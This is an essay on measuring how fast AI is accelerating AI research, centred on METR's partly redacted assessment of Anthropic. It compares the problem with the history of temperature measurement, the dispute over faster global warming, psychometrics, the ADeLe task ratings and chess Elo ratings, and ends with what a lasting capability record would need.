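Outsiders can see only part of the evidence behind the estimate for Anthropic. For 11 weeks ending in October 2026, a METR team examined staff surveys, records of computing power, and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

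Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The public evidence is the AECI trend, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which means almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which means the pace nearly tripled. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the same models and answers can show very different amounts of acceleration depending on the scale chosen for the vertical axis.

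The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Brinsa says Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later change.

Another dispute is whether Anthropic's progress became faster or jumped once and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

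But a jump and a steeper slope can occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. After leaving out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and allowing for a jump at Mythos, dprkay got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay adds that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise. dprkay also says that indices like ECI may tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

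### What hangs on the ratio

The difference between 1.1 and 2.9 matters a great deal for METR's question of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which METR is confident did not cause the acceleration, so better methods have to account for the whole speed-up. Discovering better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are about equally important, speeding up discovery by a factor of m without adding computing power for experiments requires m² times as much labour.

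If half of the earlier progress came from better methods, an overall acceleration of r requires methods to improve m = 1 + 2(r − 1) times as fast. The estimates from the assessment then imply the following:

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration in methods | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times |

Cotra's own range for a doubling is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their personal speed-up at about twelve times. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and people can feel much faster in their own work while still waiting for the same training runs. The table also assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. METR's tentative estimate is about 80% by October 2026, and other factors probably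 played a large part in late 2025. The public can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted important parts of it.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offered a different reading after the METR assessment came out. ECI's frontier trend roughly doubled its slope in mid-to-late 2024. Separated by company, that break belongs to OpenAI, and nothing similar is visible for Anthropic until late 2025. Anthropic's slope then roughly doubled as well, even on the ordinary public index. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

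An invented example shows how this can happen. Company A gains 6 points in the first year and 12 in every later year. Company B gains 7 points a year for two years and 14 a year after that:

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 118 | 114 | 118 |
| 3 | 130 | 128 | 130 |
| 4 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| 5 | 154 | 156 | 156 |

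The best score rises by 7, 11, 12, 12 and 14 points. Both companies doubled their pace, but the frontier's pace no more than doubled, because B spent its early fast years catching up with A. A large change at one company can therefore barely affect an index of the frontier.

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same event as OpenAI's, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, only a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for the break in 2024, when AI agents weren't good enough to help much. The lower estimate of 1.4 with other companies' models included fits this reading, since OpenAI's models were already on a faster trend during part of the earlier period. So does METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But if Anthropic was only catching up on a known technique, its pace should eventually settle near OpenAI's, and nostalgebraist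 notes that Anthropic is currently moving faster.

The staggered dates are also evidence against the simplest measurement artefact, a kink in ECI at a particular score, because every company's line would then bend there. OpenAI's line bent at around 130, but Anthropic's models passed 130 in mid-2024 without a visible change of pace. The dates are still consistent with Lewis's version of the artefact, because benchmarks that suit reasoning models would favour each company once it began to build strong ones.

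### The dispute over faster warming

Climatologists have been having a similar argument. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues searched four global temperature records for dates when the rate of warming changed. They found no change since the 1970s in most of the records, despite the extreme heat of 2023, which was the hottest year measured up to then. Their method could detect an increase in the warming rate only if it was at least 55%.

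Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They estimated and removed the effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. In the adjusted records, temperature has risen by around 0.35 °C a decade since 2015, compared with just under 0.2 °C a decade between 1970 and 2015. The recent rate is higher than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

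The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. For a straight line through n annual values that scatter independently around it with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the yearly slope is:

SE = σ × √(12 / (n³ − n))

With ten years of data and a scatter of 0.1 °C, the standard error of the warming trend is 0.11 °C a decade. A rise from 0.2 to 0.35 °C a decade is then 1.4 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. If removing El Niño and the other natural influences halves the scatter, the same rise is 2.7 standard errors. A full calculation would be more demanding, because temperatures in successive years are not independent and someone who picks the starting date after seeing the data needs stronger evidence. Still, the dispute is mainly about how much of the scatter researchers can explain and remove, and more years of readings will help to settle it.

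There is also a physical argument from James Hansen and colleagues, who maintain that cleaner ship fuel has sped up warming by reducing the sulphur pollution that reflects sunlight. Critics dispute the size of the effect.

Nobody in this dispute has suggested that the acceleration in warming depends on measuring temperature in degrees. One could instead measure the heat a surface radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Between 287 and 288.5 kelvin, roughly the warming since the nineteenth century, switching to this scale would change the ratio of the later warming rate to the earlier one by less than 2%. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, changing the assumed difficulty of tasks moved the corresponding ratio for AI progress from 1.1 to 2.9.

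## Could AI capability become a defined quantity, as temperature did?

Physicists can switch from one temperature scale to another and calculate the effect, because they agree on what temperature is. Early thermometer makers had no such agreement, and in 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked degrees by his own standard. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists made temperature a defined quantity. People who test AI models face some similar problems.

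### Fixed points that moved

To put numbers on a thermometer, its maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early candidates such as melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear.

The boiling point of water varied too, though it had looked more reliable. When the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best instruments still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but the vessel also affected the boiling point. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in glass and at 100.0 °C in metal. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from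 Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled.

Henry Cavendish's remedy was to hang the thermometer in the steam above the water, because the steam's temperature varied much less than the water's. About a century later, John Aitken found that the steam's steady temperature depended on dust in the air. Without dust, steam could cool below the boiling point without condensing. Chang concludes that if good fixed points don't occur in nature, "they must be manufactured".

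Before scientists had a trustworthy thermometer, they noticed that the temperatures of fixed points varied. They began with the sense of touch, then built thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is hotter but give no numbers. People first checked thermoscopes by touch, but a thermoscope can also correct touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows that its temperature is the same throughout. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for using a rough standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

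### Testing a thermometer without a thermometer

Two fixed points settle only two readings. These thermometers all agree at 0 and 100 °C:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

To find out which thermometer is right, one would have to know how each liquid's volume changes with temperature, but measuring that requires a correct thermometer. AI researchers have the same circular problem when they choose a curve relating ability to test scores, because they have no separate measurement of ability to check the curve against.

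De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he assumed would end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. Readings from mercury thermometers came closest to the temperatures he calculated this way. But the method works only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption.

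In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that, whatever the true temperature is, thermometers of one type should at least agree with each other. NYU's notes on his experiments show that mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C.

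Regnault had ruled out a rival to the air thermometer without needing a theory of heat, although he hadn't proved that air expands evenly. He also gave scientists a good instrument for developing such a theory.

### From heat engines to a constant of nature

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1848 to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. He based his scale on the theory of heat engines, and after revising it arrived at this rule:

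T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

On Thomson's scale, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. If the engine takes in 400 joules and gives off 300, the hot side's temperature is four-thirds of the cold side's, as with 400 and 300 kelvin. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour, which let scientists correct gas thermometers to match the scale.

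Until 2019, the size of the kelvin still depended on water, because metrologists defined the temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist as 273.16 kelvin. They now fix the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. For a simple gas, a rise of one kelvin adds about 2.07 × 10⁻²³ joules to the average energy of each atom. Anyone with the right equipment can reproduce the unit without a reference sample of water.

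Even now, no single thermometer covers the whole temperature scale. Mercury thermometers stop working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured that freezing point with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature, and all gave about −40 °C. The current international scale uses helium gas thermometers between 3 and 24.6 kelvin and platinum thermometers from 13.8 kelvin to 962 °C, so the two overlap by almost 11 kelvin. Benchmarks that saturate could likewise cover part of a longer scale, as long as other instruments overlap with them.

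Extending a scale without such a check is riskier. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how far pieces of clay shrank in them, and critics objected that nobody knew whether clay shrinks evenly as it gets hotter. METR's time horizons have a similar problem beyond the longest tasks that people have completed. According to Chang, quoted by NYU, the methods Wedgwood's critics used were no better established than his, and the main strength of those methods was that they agreed with each other.

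### Is AI at the stage before Regnault?

On a hopeful reading, AI capability is now where temperature was before Regnault. About 250 years passed between the first thermometers and Thomson's definition of temperature, while researchers have been building general capability scales for only a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles a thermometer with two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Gregory Lewis complains that the distances between models depend on the method, just as the distances between temperatures once depended on whether the thermometer contained mercury or alcohol.

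Researchers could run Regnault's test on AI by randomly dividing a large set of benchmarks into two halves, building an index from each, and assigning the same two models the values 130 and 150 on both. They could then check whether other models got matching scores on the two indices. Ho and colleagues did something close to this when they repeatedly left out some of their benchmarks, and the estimated rate of progress mostly stayed within about 20% of its middle value. Regnault rejected two mercury thermometers that differed by less than 2% at 350 °C. The comparison is a little unfair, because leaving out benchmarks also leaves less data, but it gives an idea of how much more consistent the AI indices would need to be.

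### The objection that there may be nothing to measure

Regnault could assume that heat and cold vary by amounts. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that nobody has shown this for mental abilities. Michell (1997) reserves "quantity" for attributes whose instances stand in ratios to each other, as lengths do. An attribute that can be ranked doesn't necessarily have such ratios, and a computer can fit numbers to test scores whether or not the ratios exist.

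Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that abilities are quantities. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell called the field pathological because it had never seriously tested this assumption and had ignored the omission. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004) that the criticism largely doesn't apply to item response theory, the approach behind ECI. They also cited the principle that scientists can't test a hypothesis in isolation from other assumptions. Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that they had misread the principle, and that his charge concerned the conduct of psychometricians rather than their models. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he maintained that users of item response models still hadn't tested the assumption.

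Thermometry favours Michell on this point. De Luc's test also relied on other assumptions, and Regnault responded by designing one that needed fewer.

Michell's preferred test, additive conjoint measurement, can do the same for AI, because it uses only the order of the success rates and doesn't assume a logistic curve. Suppose three models attempt three tasks many times each:

| Model | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
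|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The ranking is perfectly consistent. A beats B and B beats C on every task, and every model finds the tasks progressively harder. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then A's 70% on the medium task and B's 65% on the easy one imply the first line below. B's 35% on the hard task and C's 30% on the medium one imply the second:

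A − medium > B − easy

B − hard > C − medium

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives:

A − hard > C − easy

So A should succeed more often on the hard task than C does on the easy one. But A succeeds on the hard task 40% of the time, and C succeeds on the easy one 50% of the time. No set of abilities and difficulties can fit this table, whichever rising curve relates them to success rates, even though the models have a clear order.

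AI models suit this test better than people do, because a person remembers a question after the first attempt, while a model can attempt it 2,500 times with no memory of earlier attempts. That many attempts would reduce the random error in the difference between two success rates to about 1.4 percentage points. Researchers would need to choose tasks that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because models usually succeed or fail consistently on a given task, and rates of 0% and 100% provide little information. Whole benchmarks are unsuitable because each mixes tasks of different difficulty, and the mixture alone can produce violations.

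If many sets of models and tasks passed, Michell's objection would be much weaker for AI. Frequent failures would suggest that models can at best be ranked by capability, or that capability is several abilities that happen to rise together.

Physicists also trust temperature because the same number works in the laws of gases, engines and radiation. A capability scale would gain similar support if one set of values had a simple relation to computing power or pretraining loss that held for new models and unrelated kinds of work. Ivanov's formula linking ECI to loss and release date is a small step toward this, but it is based on 19 models. The evidence so far supports Michell's claim that the quantity is unproven, but not the stronger conclusion that it doesn't exist.

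### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build a scale that doesn't depend on which models people test. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person.

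Written guidelines describe each level, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In most fields of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school and level 5 to graduate study. GPT-4o used the guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of five people.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one dimension using only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the model's success rate against the questions' level on that dimension, fit a logistic curve and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If someone added many level-5 questions to the test, the model's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a value on ECI, that ability also wouldn't change when a new model came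 out.

The ratings help to predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on them and compared it with a version of Llama trained on the full text of the questions. The figures give the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Questions kept out of training | Predictor using ratings | Predictor using full text |
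|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks suggests that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. Accuracy fell most for reasoning models and was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities as lying on a ratio scale, which would allow statements such as "twice as able", but the predictions don't support this. Their predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that use only whether a rating is above or below some threshold. Renumbering levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would therefore leave its predictions essentially unchanged. The results are evidence that the levels are in the right order, but not that the step from high school to undergraduate science equals the step from undergraduate to graduate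 science.

ADeLe also has few questions at level 5 or above, and o1 already answered 84% of the whole set correctly. To estimate abilities near the top of the scale, the team adds an artificial point to each curve, assuming no success at level 20, and gives it half the total weight. They propose extending the scale with a second set of guidelines for questions now rated 5 or above. A lasting record would also need consistent ratings. If a newer model replaced GPT-4o as the rater, both would have to rate the same questions so that researchers could correct for any difference.

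### Forty years of chess ratings

One AI ability already has a record that spans decades. The Swedish Chess Computer Association began publishing ratings of chess programs in 1984, and other volunteers have since built larger lists. They use the Elo system, in which a player's expected score depends on its lead over the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The expected score follows the same logistic curve as in ECI, with a different unit.

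Chess ratings come from game results, so they need no answer key and have no maximum. Top ratings have climbed from below 2,000 to above 3,500 as better programs beat the previous best. But there is a limit in practice, because no program can average more than half a point per game against perfect play, and the strongest programs draw most games from the normal starting position. Testers therefore start games from uneven positions, which makes the programs easier to tell apart but also changes the test.

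Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so games among programs can't set the overall level. In 2000 the Swedish association lowered its entire list by 100 points to better match results against human players. The number of points separating two programs also depends on the opponents they play. Programmers often find that a new version gains more points against its predecessor than against other programs.

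Chess shows that a record can last without a physical definition when the task is narrow and old competitors remain available. Testers can still play a program from the 1990s against a current one under the same rules, but general AI capability has no equivalent of those rules.

### How to keep a record before the quantity is defined

Weather observers recorded temperatures without waiting for Thomson's definition. The global temperature record starts in 1850, two years after he first proposed one, and climatologists can still use readings from thermometers whose makers had no theory of temperature. Someone who wanted a long record of AI capability could likewise start now and keep enough detail for later researchers to recalculate it.

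The record would need private tasks, so that developers couldn't train on them. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme of this kind, called AI Technology Evaluation. According to NIST (2026), outside groups contribute data that stays hidden, developers volunteer models for testing, and NIST publishes scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, on controlling tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots, checking human genetic variants and recognising emergencies in images. The programme is still far from a general record, because each test has its own scoring measure and the published list of models contains a single example. NIST plans to test hundreds of tasks eventually.

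Old models would have to stay runnable, because they link each new test to earlier ones. The blogger datamager, who joined four versions of the Artificial Analysis index, compares the method to the SAT's. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, repeats some questions across years to keep scores comparable. AI test questions leak or become too easy, so datamager uses models as the fixed points instead, with o1's score set at 1,200. A stored model doesn't change, but companies withdraw models from sale. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but future tests will be possible only if it also lets someone run them. Models with public parameters are safer, since anyone can keep a copy.

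New tests would have to be in use before the old ones saturate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. If its maintainers had waited for saturation before commissioning a replacement, the best models might never have had informative scores on both tests. datamager replaces any test that will probably saturate within six months and lets no single test count for more than 40% of the index. In mid-2026, that meant replacing one programming test by about October.

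The keeper should publish every correction and keep the earlier figures available. It should also store the models' original answers, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, so that it can regrade them if an answer key turns out to be wrong.

The keeper would also need to be independent of developers. A university can keep a yearly publication going: Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition of Stanford University's AI Index. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a government network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States, which in July completed its first guidance on testing. Shared procedures would help different countries get the same answer, but the network doesn't yet maintain a common series.

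Some of the most useful figures exist only inside companies. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed its measures of AI-led research, oversight and computing power, published its own figures, and explained its methods so that other developers could use them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers computing power among the easiest inputs to verify. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors so that they can monitor such figures. Kaplan has said he is eager to work with other laboratories on shared measures.

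METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how far such access goes at present. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and said its redactions were meant to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Those terms can work for a single report, but an organization keeping a long series would also need a guarantee that it could publish the same measure every year, even when the developer would prefer to keep it secret.
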